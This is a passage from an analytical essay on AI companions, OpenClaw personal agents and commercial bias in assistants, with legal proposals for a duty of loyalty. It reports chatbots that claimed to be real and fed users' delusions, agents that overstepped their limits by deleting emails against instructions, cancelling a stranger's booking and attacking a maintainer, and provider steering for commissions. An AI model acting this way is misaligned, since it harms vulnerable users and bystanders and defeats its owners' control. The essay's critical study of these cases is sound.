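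The similar lawsuits add less support than one might expect from their number. Edelson also represents the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who are suing OpenAI over their son's suicide, and the heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman whose son killed her, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his paranoid delusions. A law firm picks cases with strong facts and presents them in the way most likely to win, so some of the resemblance comes from the firm. Nobody sues when a chatbot talks a user out of a delusion, and a family that never opens the chat history may not know it has a case. If the logs prove authentic, the case will show that a widely sold assistant can do this, but not how often it happens, because there is no reliable count of how many people have conversations like Jonathan's or how many of them come to harm.

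### The man who went to meet "Billie"

An earlier death involved a much more ordinary plan. Jeff Horwitz reported it for Reuters in August 2025, in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey, had never fully recovered from a stroke and had recently got lost in his own neighborhood. On Facebook Messenger he had been chatting with "Big sis Billie," a persona Meta itself had created. The chatbot flirted with him, repeatedly told him it was real, and gave him an address in New York and a door code.

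In March 2025 he packed a suitcase to visit her. His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of it, and the police told the family they could not stop him. He left that evening, hurried through the dark to catch a train, fell near a parking lot, and injured his head and neck. He died three days later. Meta declined to comment on his death.

His family gave Reuters the chat transcript, so this account depends less on a lawyer's choice of quotations. Nobody disputes who invented the persona, either. Messenger carried a notice that AI had generated the messages, but it evidently did not outweigh Billie's assurances.

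### The user's hands

In both cases, the chatbot supplied a plan and the man had to carry it out himself. That took time, and other people could see him doing it. Wongbandue's wife learned of the trip because he was packing, which gave the family several hours to argue with him. If an assistant could have arranged the trip once he said yes on his phone, she might not have found out until the car arrived.

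When Gavalas carried out the plan, he also found that there was no truck, which probably protected whoever would have been driving one. It did not protect Gavalas, since by his father's account the chatbot moved on to his suicide once the missions had failed. Wongbandue died because of the effort his trip required. An agent that booked him a taxi might have prevented the fall, but it might also have left a confused man alone in New York at night, looking for a woman who did not exist. The obstacles between a suggestion and an act are a crude safeguard, and they sometimes hurt the person they slow down.

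Neither chatbot could make payments, make bookings or write to other people on the user's behalf. The table shows what might have changed if they could.

| Step, as alleged or reported | What an agent with payment, booking and messaging tools could have done | What it could have refused or reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gavalas takes out the $250 plan | Bought it after a single approval | Declined to buy its own provider's products for a user who thinks he is married to it |
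| Gemini advises him to buy weapons "off the books" | Found sellers, written to them and paid | Refused, and alerted the provider's staff |
| The men set out for the storage center and for New York | Booked a car, a train or a room | Declined the booking, or told a relative about the trip |
| Gavalas tries to stop a truck and reach a storage room | Rented a vehicle or written to the storage company, but not used force | Refused, and reported a planned attack |
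| Gemini describes his father as a spy | Sent messages excusing him from work and family visits | Asked the father, or somebody else he trusted, to check on him |
| The last conversation | Nothing that the plan required | Dropped the persona and called for help |

The violent steps would still have needed a person. An agent would have made the preparations faster and less visible, and most of them look harmless on their own. Booking a car to a storage center is routine, so a safety check that examined only the booking would let it through. The danger is apparent only from the conversation. A companion agent has access to both, so its provider is better placed to stop such a trip than any taxi firm.

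Real tools might also have ended the user's belief in the fantasy. Gemini allegedly pretended to trace a license plate and announced, "It is them." A chatbot without tools can invent a search result like this whenever it fits the story. An agent that actually looked for the robot's delivery would have found no such shipment, though a model that stayed in character might have explained that away too. Real tools could just as plausibly have strengthened the belief, because a confirmation email from a real rental company would make a fantasy about robots and spies more believable.

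Google's defenses would probably be weaker if the chatbot could act for its user. A fantasy can be harmless while it is only text, but an agent that rents a van in character still charges a card and reserves a real van. The free speech argument depends on the harm coming from words that influence a listener, and a payment to an arms seller would be hard to describe as speech. Providers that give their companion chatbots tools may therefore take on more legal risk, even if Google wins this case.

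The right-hand column of the table depends on someone deciding to intervene, and a model playing a role is poorly placed to make that decision. Jonathan's father was the obvious person to alert, but Xia had allegedly cast him as an enemy agent. Software outside the persona, or the provider's staff, would have to decide. Google has since strengthened Gemini's own responses, according to KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*. Once Gemini detects a possible crisis, an option to reach professional help stays on the screen for the rest of the conversation, and Google says it has trained the model not to reinforce false beliefs. But a user can ignore that option, as Jonathan seems to have ignored the hotline referrals.

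A newer lawsuit, filed against Google on November 4, 2026, is about the missing alert itself. It was brought on behalf of a 13-year-old girl who had used Gemini on a school laptop. Her lawyers allege that over several months Gemini helped her plan her suicide without alerting her parents or her school, according to *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page they published at EdTech Law Center. When the user is a child, it is fairly clear whom to call. But Jonathan Gavalas was an adult who might have objected to Google phoning his father, and many adults who write dark fiction with a chatbot would be appalled if it contacted their families. Providers could avoid some of this conflict by asking each user in advance to name a *trusted contact*, someone the provider may alert to signs of harm. The user would have to do this before the chatbot turned him against the people he would have named.

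## OpenClaw: personal agents with a persona and real accounts

Jonathan Gavalas and Thongbue Wongbandue had to carry out the chatbots' plans themselves. Since November 2025, anyone with a spare computer and the patience to set it up has been able to give an AI character the means to act, including an email account, a phone number and a bank card. That month the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw, a free, open-source program. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, it began as Warelay, a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages, and took its present name on January 30, 2026, after several others. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw had more than 370,000 stars by August 2026 on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Stars work like bookmarks, so they indicate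 interest more than use.

### One file for character and caution

OpenClaw connects a separate language model, such as Claude, to the user's messaging apps, browser and files. According to Science Focus' *Calls, bills and life admin taken care of*, the user sends a WhatsApp message, OpenClaw passes it to the model, the model writes commands, the computer runs them, and the user receives a summary as a chat message. The agent can also install tools it lacks. In Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, a journalist told his agent, "Cy," to set up whatever software it needed to phone him. Cy later called and introduced itself by name in a slightly robotic voice.

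OpenClaw keeps daily notes on its interactions with the user and feeds them back to the model as memory. During setup, it prompts the user for the agent's name, personality and "vibe," such as warm or chaotic. A text file called SOUL.md defines the character, and OpenClaw adds it to the model's instructions at the start of each session. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reprints the default version, which opens, "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." The file also instructs the agent to take care with emails and public posts, to be "bold" in reading and organizing, and to try solving a problem before asking.

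So the character and much of the caution are in the same file, which anyone can edit, and a user who rewrites one may delete the other. The caution is also only text, which the model may not follow. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, read the code of twelve open-source agent projects and found that some enforce a user's refusal in code, while others only mention it in the model's instructions. A user cannot tell from talking to an agent which of these it does.

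Four of those projects were companions and four were assistants, but all used much the same parts, including timers that wake the model while the user is away. The assistants used these parts to keep track of tasks. The companions more often stored the model's guesses about the user and the relationship, wrote accounts of how the agent had spent its time alone, and treated the relationship itself as a reason to contact the user. Feng and colleagues did not run the programs, so their comparison covers what the code allows, not how often it happens.

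No single company is the provider of an OpenClaw agent. One firm supplies the model, a non-profit foundation now develops OpenClaw with sponsors that include OpenAI and Nvidia, and the user chooses the persona and the permissions. As a result, the user is the only person likely to notice when something goes wrong.

### Girlfriends as add-ons

In February 2026 the Korean developer SumeLabs released Clawra, an add-on that gives an OpenClaw agent the persona of a girlfriend. It installs software for making selfies from one reference picture and adds the new ability to the agent's SOUL.md. When the user asks what it is doing, the agent can reply with a photo of "itself" in a café. The installation steps don't reduce the agent's access, so an agent that could read its owner's email before can still read it afterward.

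ClawKit's *clawgirl* offers a rival persona, a sword-fighting immortal described in Chinese as playful and very clingy toward her owner. Her clinginess resembles the neediness in Chen and Hiniker's interviews, but this character may also have the owner's passwords. clawic's *Her* (2026) can record closeness, forms of address and the limits of affection in a file named bond.md.

These personas have had far more publicity than measured use. King of Computer Media's *Your AI Girlfriend Is Online! "Clawra" Goes Viral!* (2026) reported over 600,000 views on X for Clawra's launch. One add-on registry lists 111 installs of SumeLabs' *Clawra Selfie* and a single install of *Her*. People can also get Clawra directly from GitHub, and the registry may not count those installs, but there is no evidence here of a mass market.

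Feng and colleagues interviewed ten other users, women aged 19 to 37 who had built or modified their own companion agents. Nine described the agent as a romantic partner, and six had never programmed before. The women understood that they had themselves set the timer that started the model, but they still experienced what it did next as the agent's own choice.

### Samantha, Ade and Lev

Users who only want an assistant sometimes also give it a name and access to money. A friend of the journalist with Cy had an agent called Samantha and planned to give it a preloaded card with a $100 limit.

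*My toxic relationship with my AI assistant* is a programmer's account of nearly two months with "Ade." Ade has its own email address, phone number and server, and a payment card with a small limit, which the programmer had tried once without much success. The programmer reasoned that a human assistant would never get the boss's personal inbox, so Ade should not either. The persona led to narrower permissions here because the programmer pictured an employee, but someone who pictures a wife might well share more.

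An intern at the news site Pirate Wires (2026) took the opposite approach and let an agent named Lev write to friends and family under the intern's name. Lev read old messages to learn the intern's style, which apparently consisted mostly of "lmao". When a close friend asked the group chat for advice about work and a relationship, Lev wrote the kind of heartfelt answer that the intern always found hard to write. Then the intern's mother sent a Sabbath greeting, and Lev's reply mentioned that the intern was already in Washington. The flight was actually the next day, and she phoned in a mild panic. The article is meant to be funny and may embellish the details, but this kind of mistake is ordinary for such software.

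### What has gone wrong

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, set up OpenClaw in late January 2026 to send him a news digest each morning. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). Boyd patched the code himself. Steinberger replied that the tool was "simply not done yet" and that he meant it for people who understand the risks, according to a fuller version of the story The Star published as *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026).

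Summer Yue directs alignment at Meta, the work of keeping AI systems to what people intend. She asked her agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the conversation exceeded the model's working memory, so the software compressed it (a step called compaction). The compressed version left out her instruction to wait, and the agent started deleting emails. In posts from February 23 that Willison reproduces, she types "Do not do that" and then "STOP OPENCLAW" from her phone, but the deletions continue, and she had to run to her computer to stop them.

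*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Yue permanently lost more than 200 emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them. Yue had already removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. After the incident, the agent wrote that she was right to be upset and promised it would not happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. Ade also made such promises and broke them almost immediately.

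Purchases go wrong in a similar way. In 2025 a journalist asked Operator, an earlier agent from OpenAI, to find cheap eggs nearby. It bought a dozen for about $31 on his card.

Agents sometimes harm people who never used them. In February 2026, an agent apparently running on OpenClaw offered code to a volunteer software project. When the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the code, the agent published a post accusing him of prejudice. Willison notes that a person could have prompted the attack. In an Australian case from August, an agent exploring a gym's booking system canceled the reservation of the member at the top of a waiting list and could not put that member back. The cancellation moved the agent's user from fourth place to third.

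### Twelve kinds of failure

To sort cases like these, Wang and colleagues took 3,754 records from two public collections of AI incidents as of June 2026 and searched them for the names of 98 agent products, the tag "agentic," and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they read the sources for 950 cases and dropped those with no real agent, no actual harm, or no breakdown between the agent and the people around it. That left 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026. They also checked records outside the search and found that about 8% should have been included, which implies some 230 missed cases.

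The team rated autonomy as low when a person took part in each step and high when the agent led and the person only delegated, approved or watched. An incident can appear in more than one row.

| What failed | Incidents | Of these, at high autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent did more than the user asked | 261 | 91 |
| Users could not tell where information came from | 224 | 40 |
| Nobody noticed an error before it had effects | 152 | 38 |
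| People did not know they faced an AI, or in what role | 88 | 25 |
| Users could not easily pause or restrict the agent | 81 | 36 |
| Users saw the problem but had no time to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| The agent's behavior drifted over time | 56 | 13 |
| Users became unhealthily dependent | 54 | 5 |
| Old permissions spread to new activities | 44 | 28 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 42 | 17 |
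| Nobody could repair the damage | 42 | 20 |
| Users could not see what the agent was doing | 38 | 19 |

Most of the 54 dependency cases involved talk alone, such as that of the Florida boy who died after becoming attached to a Character.AI companion. Only five involved a system with high autonomy. Wang and colleagues give the example of a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot for months and kept his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes before a fatal crash. He relied on the car too much, but his case has little in common with Ruth's. The paper describes nobody who grew attached to a companion and then let it spend money or write for them.

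The collections depend on what journalists and complainants notice, so they would probably miss such a person. A deleted inbox is obviously a failure, but if Ruth's assistant talks her into a cruise and then books the right cabin at the right price, the software has made no error and she has no reason to report it. Wang and colleagues also found no incident in which an agent served parties with conflicting interests, as an assistant paid on commission would.

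The recorded incidents are mostly errors. Boyd's agent was not trying to win him over, and Yue's had lost an instruction. OpenClaw also often fails at ordinary tasks. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), it completed 42% of a set of errands, while a rival called Fo completed 71%. However, Fo's own builders ran that test, and OpenClaw failed some errands because it lacked the necessary tools. Better models should reduce these errors, but they would not reduce influence. They might even make it more effective, since people delegate more readily to an agent that gets things right.

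### What a message adds to a purchase

The man with the unwanted eggs lost $31, but he had a receipt. A shop may take goods back, a bank may reverse a charge, and a card limit caps the loss in advance. Messages have no equivalent protections. Boyd could patch his software, but he couldn't take back 500 texts, and apologizing to a contact would mean sending another message.

Lev's false report did little harm because it startled the intern's mother, who picked up the phone. A message that surprises nobody is much harder to catch. Ruth's daughter would have no reason to question a polite note declining a visit. She would stay home and never ask about the cruise, and any reply she sent would go to the assistant. Some OpenClaw users already have their agents summarize busy WhatsApp groups and tell them what they can ignore. An agent doing this for Ruth could include her daughter's "Is everything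 all right?" among the messages to ignore.

The recipient also has a stake. Lev's friend presumably believed that the advice came from someone who knew him, and if he learns otherwise, he may start to wonder about older messages. The Star's *Hot bots* (2026) reports that Jack Luo, a 21-year-old student, told his agent to join several platforms and then discovered that it had made him a dating profile and was screening matches. Luo said he was looking for love but the profile didn't show who he really was, so anyone who liked it was responding to a person the software had made up.

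Borges and Gill (2026), in *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, studied "Liv," an agent that operated openly. Borges built it, gave it a phone number, and put it in group chats with his friends for two months. One friend was hurt that Liv had not reacted to a photo of her baby. She had not realized that the photo was now in a memory store owned by one member of the group. Borges and Gill argue that agreeing to have an agent in a chat is different from agreeing to let it process everything there. Their evidence is Borges's own experience and twelve interviews with people in his chats, but it doesn't take a large sample to show that a user who can accept these risks for herself cannot accept them for her friends.

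Writing under the agent's own name removes part of the problem. A business that gets a WhatsApp message from Ade gets it from Ade's number rather than the programmer's. If Ruth's daughter had received a note signed by the assistant, she might have called her mother to ask about it.

### Fondness, forgiveness and permissions

If people forgive a likable agent more easily, they may let it keep access that they would take away from a dull one. *Deco* (2026), a study of AI companions based on cherished objects, offers some support for this. Eight of nine participants thought of the proposed companion as something like a pet, which made flawed output more acceptable to them. But they were judging only a proposal, and a silly remark does less harm than deleting a user's emails.

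Two other studies together suggest that users would give wider permissions to an agent with a warmer persona. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) found that warmth in a model raised both closeness and trust, although coherence seemed to matter more for trust. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 American adults, found that those who trusted AI more wanted to hand over more of a task, though respondents often wanted to keep the final decision. However, nobody in either study was fond of a particular agent, and the survey asked about preferences rather than real accounts.

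By contrast, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that users were significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent had made an error. Even among Feng's participants, most of whom regarded the agent as a partner, limits enforced in code typically followed a breakdown. Ade's owner does not accept its apologies and instead has it build a check that makes the same error impossible. The owner keeps Ade for practical reasons, as it answers within seconds and costs less than a person.

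Tiredness may explain some lax supervision. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that how closely software practitioners watch their agents depends on time and fatigue as well as trust and perceived risk. None of these studies directly tested whether an agent's warmth affects supervision. Such a test would give people the same agent with the same planned errors, make it warm for half of them and plain for the rest, and record which permissions each group withdrew.

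Casey Newton, the journalist whose dot is named Kicker, had tried Steinberger's program months earlier and described it in Platformer's *Falling in and out of love with Moltbot*. He connected it to his email and calendar within about ten minutes, spent a week on a personalized morning briefing, and uninstalled it when the briefing kept breaking.

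## Assistants that earn money from what they buy

OpenClaw is free, and the foundation that maintains it has little to gain from an agent booking one ship over another. Most other assistants belong to companies that have to pay for data centers. Part of such a company's income can depend on what users do next, so it may lose money when its assistant gives good advice.

### Ways to profit from trust

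A provider that charges a subscription earns the same whichever cruise Ruth picks, but it still has a reason to keep her paying and to move her to a more expensive plan, and a persona can help with both. In *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, Figueroa (2026) recounts that when the researcher Claire Boine downloaded Replika and set it to friendship mode, the app wrote "I miss you" and offered her a selfie within three minutes and sixteen messages. The picture was suggestive and blurred, and Boine would have had to subscribe to see it clearly.

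Meta plans to rely on commissions for Muse. A provider earns a commission only if a purchase goes through, whereas advertisers pay to show the user an ad, or for her click, whether or not she buys anything.

Intimate data makes the other sources of income more valuable. In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a paper for the European Policy Centre, Goutbeek (2026) cites research in which people disclosed more to systems that seemed more human. Goutbeek argues that these disclosures make targeted advertising more profitable. Attachment to an assistant also discourages customers from leaving. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users who had bonded with it protested so strongly that the company restored it within days.

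An agent can learn things its user never told it. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) warn in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief, that an agent with access to several accounts can infer cognitive decline or financial distress from data it gathered for unrelated errands. Ruth's assistant could use such an inference to protect her savings, but a cruise company could also use it to sell her a trip.

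### Checkout and advertising in December 2026

When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, it charged merchants a small fee on each completed purchase. OpenAI promised in *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) that the fee would not influence product results. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they had enabled Instant Checkout, along with price, quality and availability. OpenAI said this improved the user's experience, and buying without leaving the chat probably was more convenient, but it also earned OpenAI the fee. Nobody outside the company could have known how much OpenAI was motivated by users' convenience and how much by the fee.

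In March 2026, OpenAI conceded that the first version of its ChatGPT checkout had not been flexible enough and let merchants use their own checkouts, according to its *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026). On November 11, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026) described the checkout project as over. Two days later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet.

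Advertising in ChatGPT has had a smoother start. OpenAI began testing it in the United States on February 9, 2026, on the Free plan and on Go, which cost $8 a month (Fortune, 2026). In late August there were 20,000 advertisers, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. By October, over 100,000 had run campaigns, and OpenAI was offering ads in 89 countries, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal* (Hale, 2026) reported that Amazon's advertising customers gained access in September.

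ChatGPT shows labeled ads below its answers. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a custom language model infers what the user wants from several turns of the conversation and runs an auction among advertisers. If the user has personalization turned on, the system can also use past chats and memory. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* states that advertisers never see the chats and cannot alter the answers, and that the model writing the answers has no access to the ads unless the user shares one with it.

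OpenAI offers dots on its Plus and Pro plans, whose subscribers see no ads. It therefore keeps its most capable agents separate from its advertising, at least for now, by charging for the agents. But it has begun to let advertisers use their own agents. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes a test, announced in September, in which clicking on an ad opens a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. In November the company added "Business Agents" for some American online shops and services, according to its *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT*. A user talking to one of these agents at least has a chance of knowing whom it works for.

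Amazon runs a shop, sells advertising and provides an assistant. Its Alexa for Shopping can buy a product automatically once the price falls to a level the user has set, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026). It also carries sponsored prompts, for which advertisers pay by the click, according to a guide for sellers by AMALYTIX (2026). Amazon Ads, the company's advertising arm, has introduced a format for the Alexa+ assistant that takes a customer from seeing an ad to completing a purchase within one conversation, so advertisers can now buy what the British regulators call "action bundling". The pizza chain Papa Johns is among the first partners.

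Amazon claims that sponsored prompts increase purchases by 6%, according to Search Engine Land. However, a study by Marketplace Pulse suggests that advertising does not dominate the assistant's recommendations. According to My Amazon Guy's *Amazon Alexa for Shopping Doesn't Care About Amazon Product Ranking*, the study examined 12,810 recommendations from May and June and found that 14.3% were sponsored listings. Since 83% of those listings also ranked in the unpaid results, only about 2% of all recommendations were sponsored products with no unpaid ranking. The study cannot rule out a preference for products on which Amazon makes more money. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs its own products against alternatives.

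### Two hotels

A small bias can earn a provider a lot without costing any one user much. As an example with invented figures, suppose an assistant makes a million hotel bookings a year in a city with two suitable hotels. One hotel costs $600 for three nights and pays the provider a 5% commission, or $30. The other costs $640 and pays 15%, or $96. Some travelers prefer the more expensive hotel's location, and an unbiased assistant books half of all travelers into each hotel.

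Now suppose the provider lets commission count slightly in the ranking, and the more expensive hotel's share rises from 50% to 55%. The 50,000 travelers who switch would have been just as happy at the cheaper hotel.

| | Unbiased ranking | Slight bias | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bookings at $600 | 500,000 | 450,000 | −50,000 |
| Bookings at $640 | 500,000 | 550,000 | +50,000 |
| Total that travelers pay | $620 million | $622 million | +$2 million |
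| Provider's commission | $63 million | $66.3 million | +$3.3 million |

When a traveler switches, they lose $40 and the provider gains $66. The other $26 comes from the hotels, which together keep less of what travelers pay. The provider's commission income rises by about 5%. None of the 50,000 travelers has an obvious reason to complain, since each got a decent room at a price they had approved.

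A five-point shift is small compared with those in the experiments. In the shopping trial by Sabour and colleagues, the hidden aim produced a shift of 33 points. Amazon's 6% increase would be a rise of three points from a base of 50%. In this example, that would bring the provider about $2 million and cost travelers $1.2 million. Engineers who train a ranking system to increase revenue might also produce the bias without being told to or discussing hotels.

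Equal percentages would not remove the conflict, because 10% of $640 is still more than 10% of $600. A flat fee per booking would give the provider no financial reason to prefer either hotel, but it would still earn more from a booking than from no booking. Ruth's best alternative to the cruise may be a visit from her daughter, which would earn the provider no commission.

### Keeping sales out of companionship

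Figueroa, a legal scholar at Durham University, wants the law to separate commercial conversations from companionable ones and to ban undisclosed promotion in companionable ones. Figueroa argues that people talk to a companion expecting to be understood or reassured, so they don't listen to it as they would to a salesman. A companion that answers a remark about stress by recommending a mindfulness app takes advantage of that difference, even if everything it writes about the app is true. Figueroa also imagines a "ghostbot," a chatbot that imitates someone who has died, recommending products that remind the user of that person.

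American regulators have objected to disguised selling before. In 1997 the Federal Trade Commission challenged the Joe Camel campaign, which had promoted cigarettes with a cartoon character. A later statute restricts sellers who slip another company's offer into an online checkout just after the customer thinks she has finished. Figueroa reads both interventions as concerned with the setting of the sale as much as with anything false in the message. Figueroa proposes applying the same idea to chatbots by amending state laws on companion chatbots to ban advertising in the dialogue or from the chatbot's persona. This would be partly preventive, since companion apps had not yet fully adopted such advertising when Figueroa wrote.

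OpenAI has voluntarily adopted a similar restriction. Its *Ad policies* (2026), updated on November 20, exclude ads from conversations that show unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, or in which someone is vulnerable because of grief, loneliness or relationship distress. But the rule applies to individual conversations, and a passing reference to a sensitive subject does not necessarily prevent ads. If Ruth were on the Free plan, she might talk about her late husband on Monday, see no ads, and then ask about holidays on Thursday. OpenAI allows travel ads, so she could see one for a cruise, and if personalization were on, OpenAI could use her earlier chats to help select it.

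An agent that buys things would have more trouble keeping to Figueroa's line. Ruth might say, "I can't face Christmas in this house. Find me somewhere to go." She is confiding in the assistant and giving it an errand at the same time. The provider could pass the errand to a plain shopping screen with no persona and no memory of the conversation. That would respect the line, but without that memory the screen might offer her a trip on the ship where she spent her honeymoon.

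A looser version seems workable. The assistant would never suggest a purchase during a personal conversation. When the user asked to buy something, it would drop the persona, show the prices and sellers, and use only the personal details she agreed to carry over. This would stop most sales pitches disguised as sympathy. It would do little about bias in the case of the two hotels, where the traveler asked for a room and there was no advertisement to label. Preventing that kind of bias requires a rule about how the assistant chooses.

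### A duty of loyalty

A *duty of loyalty* is a legal duty to act in another person's interest and not to profit from the position without that person's informed consent. Someone who owes this duty, such as a trustee or a lawyer, is a *fiduciary*. The duty addresses a concern, also raised by a British regulator, that an AI agent may not be a "faithful servant" to its user.

More than a decade ago, the law professors Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed treating digital platforms as fiduciaries for their users' information, but the law never adopted the idea. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks thinks it failed because platforms lack features that fiduciary law requires. A social network doesn't act for its user toward a defined purpose, the user delegates little to it, and she is not vulnerable to it as a client is to a trusted lawyer. Companies now invite that kind of trust by marketing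 AI as an adviser, therapist, agent or companion.

Marks proposes that courts look at how a company markets and designs a system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how people rely on it. The company could then owe a user duties because of what its chatbot had said, even if its advertisements made no such promises. The duty of loyalty would rule out self-dealing, kickbacks and the exploitation of emotional reliance, and a company could not use standard terms of service to avoid it. On this view, a provider that let a persona call itself Ruth's friend could not take a commission on her cruise without telling her.

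Genasci Smith and colleagues derive a similar duty from delegated authority. They would impose four obligations on companies that develop and offer agents. The right-hand column shows how each one applies to Ruth.

| Obligation | In Ruth's week |
| --- | --- |
| Disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent | Tell her that the cruise seller pays commission |
| Do not steer users toward the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine their interests | Do not sell her the $250 plan if her old one met her needs |
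| Use her data only to carry out her instructions, unless she gives informed consent to more | Keep what she has said about her husband out of advertising |
| Get her explicit approval for certain high-stakes actions | Ask before paying $4,800 |

Ruth's assistant already meets the last of these, but the conflict still arose. None of the four clearly covers the note to her daughter, because no money or commercial partner is involved. Marks's ban on exploiting emotional reliance might cover it if the provider gained from keeping Ruth at home and talking to the assistant.

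The Stanford proposal is also deliberately narrow. It applies only within the task the user has delegated, and would start with sectors such as health care and finance. It probably wouldn't cover hotel bookings at first, although the brief uses the example of an agent that reserves an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper ones with better reviews.

The two works differ on whether courts or Congress should act. Marks believes courts can begin now, because they have always decided from the facts whether a relationship is fiduciary. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts would reach this result through agency law, the law on people who act for others, because it requires the user to have direct control over the agent's actions. They want Congress to create the duty. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, still a discussion draft from June 2026, would prohibit an agent's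 provider from benefiting itself to the user's detriment. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since a court can find a fiduciary relationship without finding an agency. Legislation would still give companies clearer notice than a series of lawsuits.

According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions*, Noam Kolt of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem argues that the usual tools of agency law (designing incentives, monitoring and enforcement) do not work well on software that operates at a speed and volume no human could match. A homeowner can check on an estate agent by asking to see every offer, but nobody can read every comparison behind a million hotel bookings.

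Kolt would make agents' behavior easy to understand and divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users according to who can prevent or repair the harm. Kolt also wants agents to consider people other than their user. A pure duty of loyalty would not require this, and the agent that canceled a stranger's gym reservation was in a way loyal to its user.

### Whether loyalty is practical

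The law can state much of a provider's duty of loyalty as a list of things it may not do. For example, it can forbid commissions to affect how hotels are ranked without deciding which hotel is best. This partly answers the fair objection that nobody knows what loyalty to Ruth requires. The cruise might be a foolish expense or the best fortnight of her widowhood, and a provider that tried to decide would be meddling. Some cases would still be hard, such as when a judge has to decide whether an extra $40 on a $600 room "materially" undermines a traveler's interests.

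Some parts of the duty are easier to audit than others. A regulator could send identical hotel requests to two copies of an assistant, only one of which had information about commissions. With about 1,600 requests to each copy, the regulator would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point bias at the usual 5% significance level. Sending that many requests would be easy for a regulator but impractical for a traveler. The provider would have to supply the copies, however, and the test would not work on Ruth's cruise, because it grew out of months of conversation that nobody could repeat with an identical user.

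Private lawsuits would not be enough to enforce the duty either, because users cannot see this kind of steering and each of them loses little, as Genasci Smith and colleagues observe. They want companies to report incidents to the FTC, including harmful departures from users' instructions. That would catch some bad bookings, but a provider is unlikely to report a slight preference that it has not looked for, so the regulator would need the power to run its own tests.

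A second objection is about who pays for free assistants. OpenAI argues that ads help to fund its Free and Go plans. People on the Free plan can turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation, and many people would rather see ads. A duty of loyalty need not forbid that arrangement, since a labeled ad below an honest answer doesn't change the answer, but it would forbid raising the same money by biasing the answer.

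In the hotel example, the provider could replace its extra $3.3 million by charging every traveler $3.30 per booking. Travelers as a group would be slightly worse off, since the bias costs them only $2 each on average and hotels cover the rest. But the fee is visible and everyone pays it, while the bias costs one traveler in twenty $40, most likely someone who trusted the assistant too much to check. Someone who cannot afford the fee might reasonably prefer the bias. A loyal assistant can accept that choice if the consent is informed, though a later section discusses how much consent means when the person depends on the assistant.

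Disclosure is the most popular remedy and perhaps the weakest for a companion. If Ruth's assistant told her it earned a commission, she might see this as honesty and trust it more. No study described here has tested that reaction in people attached to an AI, but the openly persuasive chatbot in the trial by Velez and colleagues still changed minds. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that disclosure helps only people who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and who have an alternative.

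A better disclosure would show the alternative as well as the conflict, such as "This hotel pays us $96. The other one is $40 cheaper and pays us $30." The traveler could then compare the two. But the user would still have to resist the assistant's influence, which is why both fiduciary proposals also restrict what the provider may do. If a user later claims that a purchase resulted from undue influence, courts may treat the provider's profit as evidence.

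### Character.AI's new owner

All these duties would fall on the company that runs the assistant, and that company can change. Character.AI, which investors once valued at over $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

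In early December a buyer won Character.AI at auction with a bid of over $32 million, though a court still has to approve the sale. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (Character.AI, 2026), the service will keep running and user data will transfer to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. If the court approves the sale, an adult who has confided in a character for two years will be able to keep talking to it, but a different company will own everything he told it.

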